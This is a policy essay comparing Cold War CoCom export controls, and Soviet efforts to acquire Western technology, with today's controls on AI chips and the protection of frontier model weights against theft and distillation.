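# What Cold War technology acquisition history suggests about containing frontier model weights

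## What was controlled in the Cold War and what is guarded in AI today

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. They worked mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body whose members agreed on lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to the East. The Soviet bloc still bought, smuggled and stole what it could. In a similar contest today, the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the companies that build the most capable AI models try to protect the files containing those models from thieves, including foreign intelligence services. How much the Cold War record can teach about AI depends on how closely the things people guard today resemble the things CoCom controlled.

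### CoCom from 1949 to 1994

CoCom grew out of post-war talks between the United States, Britain and France, which the Berlin crisis, the communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic test made urgent. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the governments agreed on the framework in November 1949 and CoCom began work on 1 January 1950. The founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. By the time *Finding Common Ground* was published by the National Academies in 1991, Spain and Australia had brought the membership to 17. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed outside to protect their neutrality, although Sweden and Switzerland,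 which made some of the same goods as CoCom members, cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

CoCom's members had a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty, to follow rules adopted unanimously, and CoCom had no means of enforcing those rules. It kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the argument because it covered dual-use technology, meaning goods or knowledge with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines.

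The embargo mainly targeted the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, but it also covered China, Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam. During the Korean War, the Western allies set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, which applied harsher rules to China than those for the Soviet Union. The difference disappeared in 1957, and in 1985 CoCom accepted an American proposal to treat China more leniently than the other targets.

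The embargo followed from a military choice. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991), the NATO governments concluded in the early 1950s that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons, and decided to rely on better weapons instead. That strategy committed them to keeping the technology from the Soviet bloc and to producing new generations of it, since any advantage would wear off.

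The agreement on which countries to target ended with the Cold War. CoCom's 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control body that succeeded it in 1996. Wassenaar is much looser. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a scholarly comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, points out that the arrangement names no target countries, leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned, and includes Russia. The United States has therefore built its present controls on its own or in small groups of allies.

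### Products, keystone equipment and know-how

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's head of research asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study the export of American technology. J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, which had four subcommittees covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. The task force's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report. Much of the debate still relies on its central distinction.

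A product, in this scheme, is a finished item such as a computer. Keystone equipment completes a production line and lets a factory use all of it. The task force considered a piece of equipment keystone if it was the only unique item the line required and everything else was general-purpose. Know-how is detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture, including the reasons behind a design and the alternatives to it. The buyer of a product can use it, and the buyer of keystone equipment can improve factories it already has. A country that acquires know-how can design and build a whole range of products, then develop better ones.

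Bucy and his colleagues thought the export control system had its priorities reversed, because officials spent most of their time on product sales. They held that taking a product apart was "rarely an effective technique" for discovering how its maker had built it. They ranked 17 channels by how much know-how each one transferred. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching. Product sales without maintenance data ranked near the bottom, with sales brochures and trade exhibits. A channel was effective when the seller actively helped over several years, answering questions as the receiving engineers tried things and ran into problems. The task force recommended tight control of know-how and keystone equipment, and quick approval for most products. It said officials should judge a product by what it enabled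 its owner to do and give little weight to the buyer's promises about its use.

The ranking rested on expert judgement, not measurement. The task force admitted that it was arbitrary, and its panels included executives from Boeing, General Electric and Intel, whose companies stood to gain from easier product sales. But the four subcommittees reached much the same ranking for very different industries, and Congress endorsed the recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Know-how is hard to control in practice because the same knowledge serves civilian and military production. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the change of focus widened the controls. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies came to span fifteen broad fields.

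### Weights, compute and open release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units, and they largely determine what the model produces. Developers set the weights through training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a process in several stages, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights based on examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power.

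Running a model, or inference, means putting a question or task through the finished weights to get an output. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers also depend on algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. These exist in code, documents and people's heads.

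Companies usually keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, so customers can use a model without getting the file. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the software used for training, so they are usually not fully open source. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The Bucy task force had similarly described the release of know-how as irreversible.

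A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's abilities this way with only a customer's access.

### How the two cases correspond

| Cold War | AI today | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone equipment, such as computer-controlled production and test machines | Chipmaking tools and AI chips | Physical goods that are hard to replace | A model needs chips to run, as well as to train |
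| Design and manufacturing know-how | Algorithmic insights | The holder can build and improve products of its own | Much of it is already in code and documents, which travel more easily than a factory's experience |
| A finished product, such as a computer | Weights | Useful in itself, and a poor guide to how its maker produced it | One copy yields any number of further copies at almost no cost |
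| Reverse engineering | Distillation | Works backwards from what the product does | Requires access to the model, not possession of it |
| Widely sold goods that CoCom dropped from its lists | Open-weight models | Too widely available to control | The developer makes them available by choice, in a single step |

The match between equipment and chips is fairly close. Much of a data centre is general-purpose goods such as buildings, cables and cooling, and the specialised chips make it fit for frontier AI, so they come close to passing Bucy's keystone test. Unlike machine tools, chips are also needed to use the product they help make. A submarine can sail without the lathe that cut its propeller, but weights are useless without compute. Limiting a rival's chips therefore limits both what it can do with a stolen model and what it can train itself.

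The match between weights and products is weaker, which undermines Bucy's advice. The task force could be relaxed about most products because each sale handed over one unit, and the buyer could not readily make more. Someone who takes a weight file can make more simply by copying it, and can also change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, warns that users can tamper with open models at will and trivially disable safeguards such as content filters. The same would hold for stolen weights. A thief could also train them further for its own purposes, which gives weights some of the value that the task force found in know-how.

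Cold War officials did have to deal with one good of this kind, software. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) compared it with the supercomputer. A supercomputer was large, came from one of a few suppliers in batches of tens or hundreds, carried a serial number, and needed its maker's support for years, so the seller could keep track of it. Software was "easy to conceal and easy to duplicate", and anyone with a single copy in the United States could send it abroad over a telephone line. The subpanel saw only two reasonable policies, which were to lift controls on whatever was readily available and to guard the rest tightly, especially the source code. Developers of frontier models face much the same choice between publishing weights and guarding them closely.

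### Copying, immediate use and ageing

A stolen machine is visibly missing, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. The file is also easy to carry, since a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarises a study that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, attackers have 38 distinct ways to reach such a file.

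The second difference is speed of use. A country that acquired a machine tool or a set of drawings still had to absorb it, turning it into something its own industry could produce and use, which took trained people, spare parts and suppliers. Weights work as soon as someone loads them on suitable hardware with the software to run them. A thief can use them without understanding how the developer trained the model, but still needs enough chips, and serving a frontier model to a whole army or economy takes far more of them than trying it out.

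Weights also lose their advantage quickly as other models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 matched a score on a common index that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they were released. The gap can be wider for particular skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured that gap on hacking and computer defence. So a rival that steals the weights of a model already on the market gains, very roughly, the few months before it could download something as good. Stealing an unreleased model would gain it more, but these comparisons don't cover unreleased models.

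Ageing is only partly reassuring, though, because an old weight file runs as well as it did on its first day. A model two generations behind matters little if the worry is that a rival state will draw level. But if the model is capable of helping someone break into a power grid, it keeps that ability even after better models appear elsewhere.

CoCom governed sales that companies wanted to make, while the weights of closed models are not for sale, so private firms do most of the guarding. Today's rival is also stronger. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry point out that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has large export markets, can recruit specialists from abroad, and controls minerals that chipmakers need.

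### Delay as the measure of success

The National Academies wrote that American export controls in the Cold War aimed to "prevent or delay" improvements in the other side's forces. The Bucy task force sought only to delay them. It wanted to protect lead time, meaning how long one side has a capability before the other, which it called "extremely perishable". When both countries are on the same path of small improvements, the gap narrows whatever the controls, because the follower can add common knowledge to its own advances while the leader has to make each advance itself. The task force thought breakthroughs were easier to protect, because few people understand them at first and those people recognize their importance. It wanted officials to deny the other side all the key elements of a breakthrough. Where both countries were on the same path, officials were to compare what the receiving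 country would gain from a transfer now with what it would eventually have gained anyway.

The success of AI containment can be measured by the same comparison, as how much later a rival gets a capability than it would have without the controls. A year's delay still counts if the weights then leak. Perfect security around one weights file delays a rival by only four months if the rival trains an equal model in that time.

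Much of the disagreement about whether CoCom worked comes from how success is measured. Galeev and Sastry say it effectively worked, despite poor enforcement. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges it a clear failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal. The study finds success harder to judge if the aim was only to keep a Western lead, because the lead lasted but the inefficient Soviet economy helped preserve it. The leading side also has to use the time that controls gain. The Bucy task force treated vigorous research, along with export controls, as a source of lead time. For AI, one might add defensive work, such as using a new model to find software flaws and repairing them before a rival has a model that can find them.

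## How CoCom licensed exports and what the system cost

CoCom's members agreed in Paris on which goods to control, and each government, rather than CoCom itself, then licensed its own companies' exports under its own law. Most of the system's measurable cost fell on trade between Western countries, because a government that wanted to keep computers out of Moscow also had to monitor the computers its companies sent to Vienna or Singapore.

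### Lists, licences and vetoes

The industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, had three parts. Members agreed not to sell anything on the first part to a communist country unless CoCom approved an exception. They could sell goods on the second part up to a fixed quantity. Goods on the third part needed no permission, but the exporting government had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom. The entries described goods by technical specification, in ten groups that ran from metalworking machinery to rubber products. The list was officially confidential, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* pointed out that anyone could reconstruct it by taking the published American list and crossing out the items that only the United States controlled.

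Members reviewed the lists every three or four years. Governments sent in proposals at least four months ahead, responded to each other's, and then negotiated in two rounds. American officials looked at each item's civilian and military uses, whether communist or neutral countries already made it, and whether a buyer could extract the technology by taking the product apart. The scholars Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the embargo list's length from published national lists and private interviews. They counted 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut the list to 170 items in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. It grew to 161 by 1965 and stood at 149 in 1976.

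An exporter applied to its own government for a licence. If the item was under embargo and the buyer was in a communist country, the government asked CoCom in Paris for an exception, meaning permission for that one sale. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another member's sale, but few did. The table uses figures from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Its approved and rejected columns leave out cases that governments withdrew or that were still pending.

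| Year | Requests | Approved | Rejected | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | $214 million |

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom rejected in 1977, so in practice the veto was American. American officials could also delay cases, so the low rejection rate understates American influence. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, then allowed a two-week extension and further weekly ones if the requesting government agreed. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. An American working group from five departments, advised by the CIA, reviewed each request and referred disagreements to two higher committees. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined 76 requests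 from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed.

A government that lost a vote could still go ahead with the sale under CoCom's rules for "national interest exceptions", which a State Department official thought members had used about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case away from CoCom. Britain did this when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, preferring to settle it with the other governments at the highest level.

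The United States was the only CoCom member that still controlled goods after their sale, so a French company that had bought a machine under an American licence needed a second American licence to resell it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 report by a panel of former officials, executives and academics, found that the rule often applied to foreign equipment with American parts, and even to foreign products made with American technology. Most CoCom governments regarded the rule as a breach of their sovereignty and refused to help enforce it.

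Foreign companies seem to have largely ignored the rule. American-headquartered companies and their affiliates submitted about 90 percent of re-export applications by value, although trade within companies made up only an estimated 30 to 40 percent of American exports. The panel concluded that independent foreign firms either did not know the rule or did not take it seriously. The rule was also redundant for most goods going from a CoCom country to the East, because that country's government already required its own licence.

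### Why exceptions multiplied under détente

During détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow through most of the 1970s, exceptions became a normal way of trading. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, unadjusted for inflation. Their number rose from roughly 500 a year in 1971–73 to 1,646 in 1975. These counts clearly show an increase, though they don't support the figure of thousands a year given in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

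One reason was that the American government now wanted some of the sales. Henry Kissinger, who ran President Nixon's foreign policy, hoped that trade and investment would gradually tie the Soviet economy to the rest of the world. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 222* (1973) recorded Nixon's decision that June to keep CoCom in its existing form as the main way of coordinating controls, so any sale above the agreed limits had to go through as an exception.

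American companies also led the world in computers, which were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list. This is why the United States asked for about half of all the exceptions, even though it had the strictest controls. In 1977 computers made up well over half the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved. Other members noticed, and asked for more exceptions themselves.

Washington had also lost the means to make its allies hold back. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act, an American law, provided for cutting off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the East, but no president ever did so. In the early years, CoCom's approval of a sale as an exception had given presidents grounds to let the aid continue.

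Some exceptions did serious damage. The Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. Many other exceptions may have been routine, because the list set fixed specifications and more ordinary goods exceeded them as products improved. Requests fell by two-fifths in 1976, just after the 1974–75 list review, as one would expect if outdated entries had been causing many of them.

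### The 1974 limit on computers

The clearest example of officials drawing such a line is the American decision on computers in 1974. Late in 1973 Nixon asked his Council on International Economic Policy which computers and computer-making technology the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. Gus Weiss, who led the study, later described its reasoning in *Duping the Soviets*, a history published by the CIA.

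The Soviet Union had little foreign currency to spend on computers. The study assumed it would spend what it had on the most powerful machines, which were also the most dangerous to sell because governments used them for nuclear weapons calculations and code-breaking. American companies therefore stood to earn little from the trade, while the security risk was large. The study recommended that CoCom release moderately more powerful machines but tightly limit exports of the technology for making them.

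Nixon accepted this in March 1974. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the limit for simplified approval from a processing data rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. This rate was roughly the number of bits that a computer's central processor could handle each second. Officials were to review faster computers case by case and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The memorandum was therefore slightly less strict than the ban on exporting the largest computers that Weiss remembered.

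Sales of computers under the limit still had conditions. The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), a file that includes the memorandum's attachment, describes how the plan was meant to work. CoCom would approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer and the use. The buyer would have to sign a statement promising peaceful use and access to the site. The seller would have to visit every month, or every quarter for weaker machines, and report on how the buyer was using the computer.

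The restrictions on production technology were even more detailed. A communist factory could learn to make the drive mechanism of a magnetic disk unit, but not the magnetic heads or the disk surfaces. It could build some computer systems with Western help, but only up to the old limit of 8 million bits per second. Two years before the Bucy report, officials were already trying to sell finished machines while withholding the knowledge needed to make the difficult parts.

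The limit held for about two and a half years. In October 1976 President Ford made an exception and approved the sale of a Control Data computer system to China, although the sale did not meet the safeguards and broke the memorandum's rule that China and the Soviet Union should get the same treatment. The Secretary of State had concluded that the sale served American foreign policy, and the Secretary of Defense had concluded that, under special conditions, it would not significantly increase China's military strength. The approval included a statement that it set no precedent.

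Weiss credited the memorandum with stopping the Western help that the Soviet Union needed to build a supercomputer. But he had designed the policy, and his account also describes badly organised Soviet factories and poor quality control, so it is hard to say how much the limit contributed. The limit also gave the Soviet Union more reason to get the technology covertly. In December 1976 the council's executive director wrote to George Bush, then head of the CIA, to ask for help detecting such attempts, because American intelligence was mostly discovering them by accident.

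Exporters and officials can both apply a numerical limit, but someone has to keep updating it as technology improves. The United States now sets similar performance limits for AI chips, and had to adjust them in October 2023 after companies found ways around the first version.

### Why controls spread, and whether that weakened them

Cold War officials usually said they wanted a narrow list. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that controls spread anyway, for three reasons.

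The Soviet economy was hard to separate from the Soviet military, because stronger civilian industry could support a stronger army. Whenever the threat seemed to grow, as after the outbreak of the Korean War or the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials argued for restricting exports to the wider economy as well as military goods. The Bucy report added to the pressure by supporting controls even on commercial computers, because their widespread use would better prepare Soviet society to develop and exploit advanced technology.

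Presidents also used export controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the technology. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. At other times the State Department wanted to relax controls to encourage arms agreements. Companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy that made it impossible to plan. In the best-known case, Carter refused in July 1978 to license the American company Sperry-Univac to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He changed his mind in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

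Domestic politics also encouraged officials to refuse licences. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet military. One was the Kama River plant, which was built with Western equipment and made trucks that carried troops into Afghanistan. An official who approved a harmful sale could expect public blame, while few people would notice an unnecessary refusal. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world.

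Lind and Mastanduno argue that this growth weakened enforcement, because it gave officials more applications to judge and allies more reason to defect. In the 1960s, they say, CoCom worked reasonably well with a narrow embargo on militarily significant goods. The item counts only partly support this argument. The list was far shorter in the 1960s than during the Korean War, but discipline slipped in the 1970s even though the list had not grown. It had 161 items in 1965 and 149 in 1976. Détente explains the slip better than the length of the list does, since governments wanted the sales. The Soviet Union was also trying harder to acquire technology, having reorganised its technical intelligence service in 1970.

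A control list can grow to cover more goods without gaining any entries. Once manufacturers put microprocessors into all kinds of equipment, the entry for computers covered products that nobody would call computers. In 1985 the Commerce Department approved about $26.1 billion of exports under that entry through individual licences alone, while the United States exported only $15 billion of computers. The National Academies attributed the difference mainly to how the list classified goods.

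One company spent 910 days getting a licence to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. Such spectrometers were not on the American control list, but this one needed a licence because it contained microprocessors and disk drives of kinds that factories in several countries made by the million. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to the Soviet bloc.

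The evidence that broad controls hurt enforcement is strongest for the American system of the 1980s. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in the 1981 fiscal year to 122,606 in 1985, partly because more exporters were obeying the rules. In the panel's sample, 90 percent of applications were for exports to non-communist countries. A third of these were for goods minor enough that members could send them even to the Soviet bloc without asking CoCom first. Officials spent about as long on minor goods as on important ones. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

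### The estimate of $9.3 billion

Nobody had produced a credible figure for what the controls cost the American economy, so the panel commissioned one from the economist William Finan. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the total for 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs.

| Component | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to other Western countries | 5.9 | Extrapolation from one industry |
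| Lost sales to communist countries | 1.4 | Assumed share of the trade that allies were doing |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 | Survey of exporters |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 | Share of lost sales revenue |
| Licences refused | 0.5 | Actual value in 1985 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | Share of lost sales revenue |

The largest figure came from analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify and measure substances. In April 1984 the Commerce Department dropped licensing requirements for about half the categories of these instruments, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. The reversal gave the panel's consultants a rare chance to compare exports with and without the controls. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, they found that exports were about 7 percent higher than expected when the controls were removed and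 12 percent lower when they were reimposed.

Finan took 10 percent as a middle value and applied it to all goods that American companies shipped under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada. For other Western countries, he adjusted the rate based on interviews about how badly the controls affected trade there. He assumed half the rate for goods under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and a tenth of the rate for related goods that needed no application. The results for the three groups were $3.8 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.6 billion. To estimate lost jobs, he multiplied total lost exports of $7.3 billion by 25,800 jobs per billion.

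Finan's total compares the American system with one in which every CoCom country ran the same controls, so it mostly measures the cost of being stricter and slower than the allies. An embargo that all of them enforced equally would have cost American companies much less. The panel's survey of 170 exporters points to the same source of loss. Just over half reported that they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would rather buy elsewhere to avoid them. American companies waited an average of 54 days for a licence after posting an application, while Japan's trade ministry usually answered within two or three days when the buyer was in a non-communist country.

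The total is still rough, because it rests on data from one industry over about 18 months and on Finan's judgement of the rates for most other trade. He called it an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it too low, since it left out long-term damage to customer relations and the effect on foreign firms that used American parts. But he also inflated it by counting some losses twice. He added lost profits and research spending to lost sales, although part of the lost revenue would have paid for both.

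Lost sales also differ from the loss to the whole economy, because workers and factories that lose one customer can often serve another. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warns that lost sales alone are likely to be an inaccurate measure, and *The Domestic Costs of Sanctions on Foreign Commerce* (1999) argues that the net cost of trade sanctions is smaller than the trade they stop. The panel published the estimate as a frame of reference and did not base its recommendations on it. A cost of several billion dollars a year is plausible, but the study cannot establish a more exact figure.

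### The Pentagon's answer

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense whose office oversaw export controls, rejected the report. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* quotes him as calling the panel "a group of largely interested parties" and complaining of unproven assertions. The panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, and its survey asked companies about rules they disliked. But its chairman, Lew Allen, had led the Air Force and the National Security Agency. Its members also included Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, and Bobby Inman, who had released the 1982 CIA report on a "hemorrhage" of technology that started the move to stricter controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reports that members defended some controls as effective and desirable but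 objected to "overzealous" use of them.

A study the Pentagon sponsored in 1985 estimated what the controls saved. It reviewed about 2,000 licence applications, mainly ones the government had rejected for direct exports to the Soviet bloc. Military and technical experts picked out 79 that involved important, up-to-date technology. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. The United States and its NATO allies would have had to spend between $7.3 billion and $14.6 billion more on defence over the same period to keep up.

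The National Academies found that the study did not ask whether the Soviet Union could have got the same technology elsewhere, or whether it could have used it. The study also treated a refused licence as permanent denial, an assumption that becomes less realistic every year. The Pentagon did not supply the supporting data when the panel asked for it. Nothing in the study's text supported another Pentagon claim, that the Soviet acquisition programme might be costing the West $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

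Spread over 13 years, the avoided defence spending comes to between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion a year, compared with Finan's $9.3 billion. The two estimates cover different exports, so they don't show that the controls cost about ten times what they saved. The Pentagon counted the benefit of refusing 79 sensitive sales to the Soviet bloc, while Finan counted mainly the cost of slow and unusual rules for trade with friendly countries. A government could have kept most of that benefit while avoiding much of that cost.

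The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* found that most of the benefit of export controls came from a narrow range of goods, such as equipment for making dense semiconductors, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments. Finan estimated that 94 percent of licensed American sales, by value, fell below the most sensitive level, and that 97 percent went to Western destinations. The National Academies report recommended that the allies agree on common controls for the sensitive goods and drop some of the controls on trade among themselves. For AI, similar trade costs would come mainly from controls on chips, which companies sell all over the world, and much less from guarding closed weights.

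### Friction with allies and the cost of enforcement

The allies had complained long before the 1980s. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop sales of large steel pipe for a pipeline that would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would block the proposal in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain ignored the NATO decision, and the United States could not stop Italy and Japan from selling. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry. Many Europeans suspected the real aim was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

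Similar suspicions arose in later cases. French officials told the study's researchers that some members blocked sales of a new product until their own companies could make it. West German officials complained that American decisions were slow and unpredictable. Officials in both countries objected to the way Washington handled dual-use goods, but they accepted the need to control military exports, and neither government wanted to end CoCom. Some also said they had no legal power to impose the controls on selling know-how that the Bucy report recommended.

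Enforcement was thin for much of this period. The Commerce Department's compliance division had three professional employees to review 2,324 intelligence reports in the 1975 fiscal year, according to a draft study in the CIA file. The division made 29 checks before licensing and 76 after shipment. Of the 51 cases in the draft, 46 involved CoCom-controlled goods bound for communist countries, worth about $9.5 million in all. More than half of the 51 cases began with information from other businesses. The division had no systematic way of finding deliberate diversion and could not feasibly inspect most industrial exports.

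The US government put much more into enforcement in the 1980s. Under Operation Exodus, the Customs Service seized or held many shipments that lacked proper licences. The National Academies found that the campaign and the publicity around it clearly improved compliance, because many small exporters had not known that their products needed a licence. The panel could not tell whether the campaign also reduced deliberate diversion. Smugglers already know the rules and have other ways to avoid a customs check.

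Companies did much of the daily enforcement. They had to classify their products under more than 570 pages of regulations, check buyers against a list of banned parties and keep records of every shipment. Small firms found this hardest. Their applications to export to non-communist countries took 25 percent longer to process than those of large exporters, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them.

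In May 1985 the Commerce Department extended some of these duties to the foreign distributors and customers who received goods under American bulk licences, and required them to open their records to inspection. Over the next year, the licence holders in the panel's survey lost or removed 32 percent of these foreign partners. Half of the departures had ordinary business causes or followed the lifting of controls, but in 40 percent the partner refused to comply or the expense was too great. Most of them kept buying American goods under other licences, though some began looking for suppliers elsewhere.

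## How the Soviet bloc obtained controlled technology

Western licensing officers ruled only on the sales that exporters declared. To get technology that those officers would have refused to license, the Soviet Union ran a large purchasing and espionage effort. The fullest public account is a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which describes how Soviet ministries ordered Western technology and what they received.

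### From request to annual report

In the early 1980s the Soviet Ministry of the Electronics Industry asked the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) for an American memory-chip tester made by Fairchild's Xincom business. The VPK coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons, and its members included the ministers of most of the defence industries. It turned such requests into a list of "requirements", each with a priority and a budget, and assigned this one to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. They got the tester, and Soviet engineers saved several hundred person-years of work by copying ideas from its design.

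Most requests came from design bureaus in twelve industries. Soviet standards required designers to compare their work with the best foreign equivalent at several stages, so they always had a reason to ask for more. An entry on the list might name the firm, and sometimes the person, that had the item. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. It allotted more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system and more than 1.25 million for a MK 46 torpedo.

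The KGB collected technology through Directorate T, the science and technology arm of its foreign intelligence service. The directorate had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in units called Line X, usually posing as science attachés or trade officials, and most had scientific training.

Sources disagree on whether the KGB founded Directorate T in 1963 or 1970. A remark by William Casey, the director of the CIA, supports the earlier date but is too imprecise to settle the question. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), Casey said that the KGB's specialised technology organisation had been recruiting about 100 young scientists and engineers a year for 15 years, which would mean the recruiting began in about 1967. The simplest explanation is that the directorate,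 or something very like it, already existed when the Soviet leadership reorganised technical intelligence in 1970.

The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all expected to collect technology. It probably met two to ten times as many collection requirements as the KGB for five of the defence ministries, including those for missiles, nuclear weapons and radar. The Pentagon attributed this to GRU officers' technical background, bolder methods and wider choice of cover jobs, some of them with the Soviet airline and merchant fleet. East European services also collected for the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), often in return for economic concessions to their countries. The East Germans, Poles and Hungarians were among the most successful, partly because Western companies were less wary of them than of Russians.

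The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what the collectors brought in and monitored how industry used it. Each ministry then assessed its acquisitions, and the VPK combined the assessments into a yearly report for the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. The report gave the number of documents and samples obtained, requirements met and rubles saved.

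### The VPK's results

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements issued | More than 3,500 a year | Early 1980s |
| Requirements met, wholly or partly | About one-third each year | Early 1980s |
| Requirements fully met | More than 3,500 in five years | 1976–80 |
| Hardware acquired | 6,000 to 10,000 pieces a year, about half of them used in military research | Early 1980s |
| Documents acquired | About 100,000 a year, a fifth of them used in military research | Early 1980s |
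| Share of fully met requirements collected by Soviet and East European intelligence | 60 to 70 percent | Late 1970s and early 1980s |
| Intelligence services' share of the most valued acquisitions | About 90 percent | Late 1970s and early 1980s |
| Share of the most valued acquisitions under some form of Western control | About 70 percent | 1976 to early 1980s |

These figures call for some caution because they come from the Soviet ministries' own reports and the Pentagon published them to support tighter controls. The reports were among the documents that the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov gave to French intelligence. The white paper acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important, but still calls the estimates conservative. It also says that virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year, benefited from Western technology.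 But a project counted as benefiting even if Western material only raised its technical level. Western material changed the technical approach of only about a hundred projects a year and prompted several hundred new ones.

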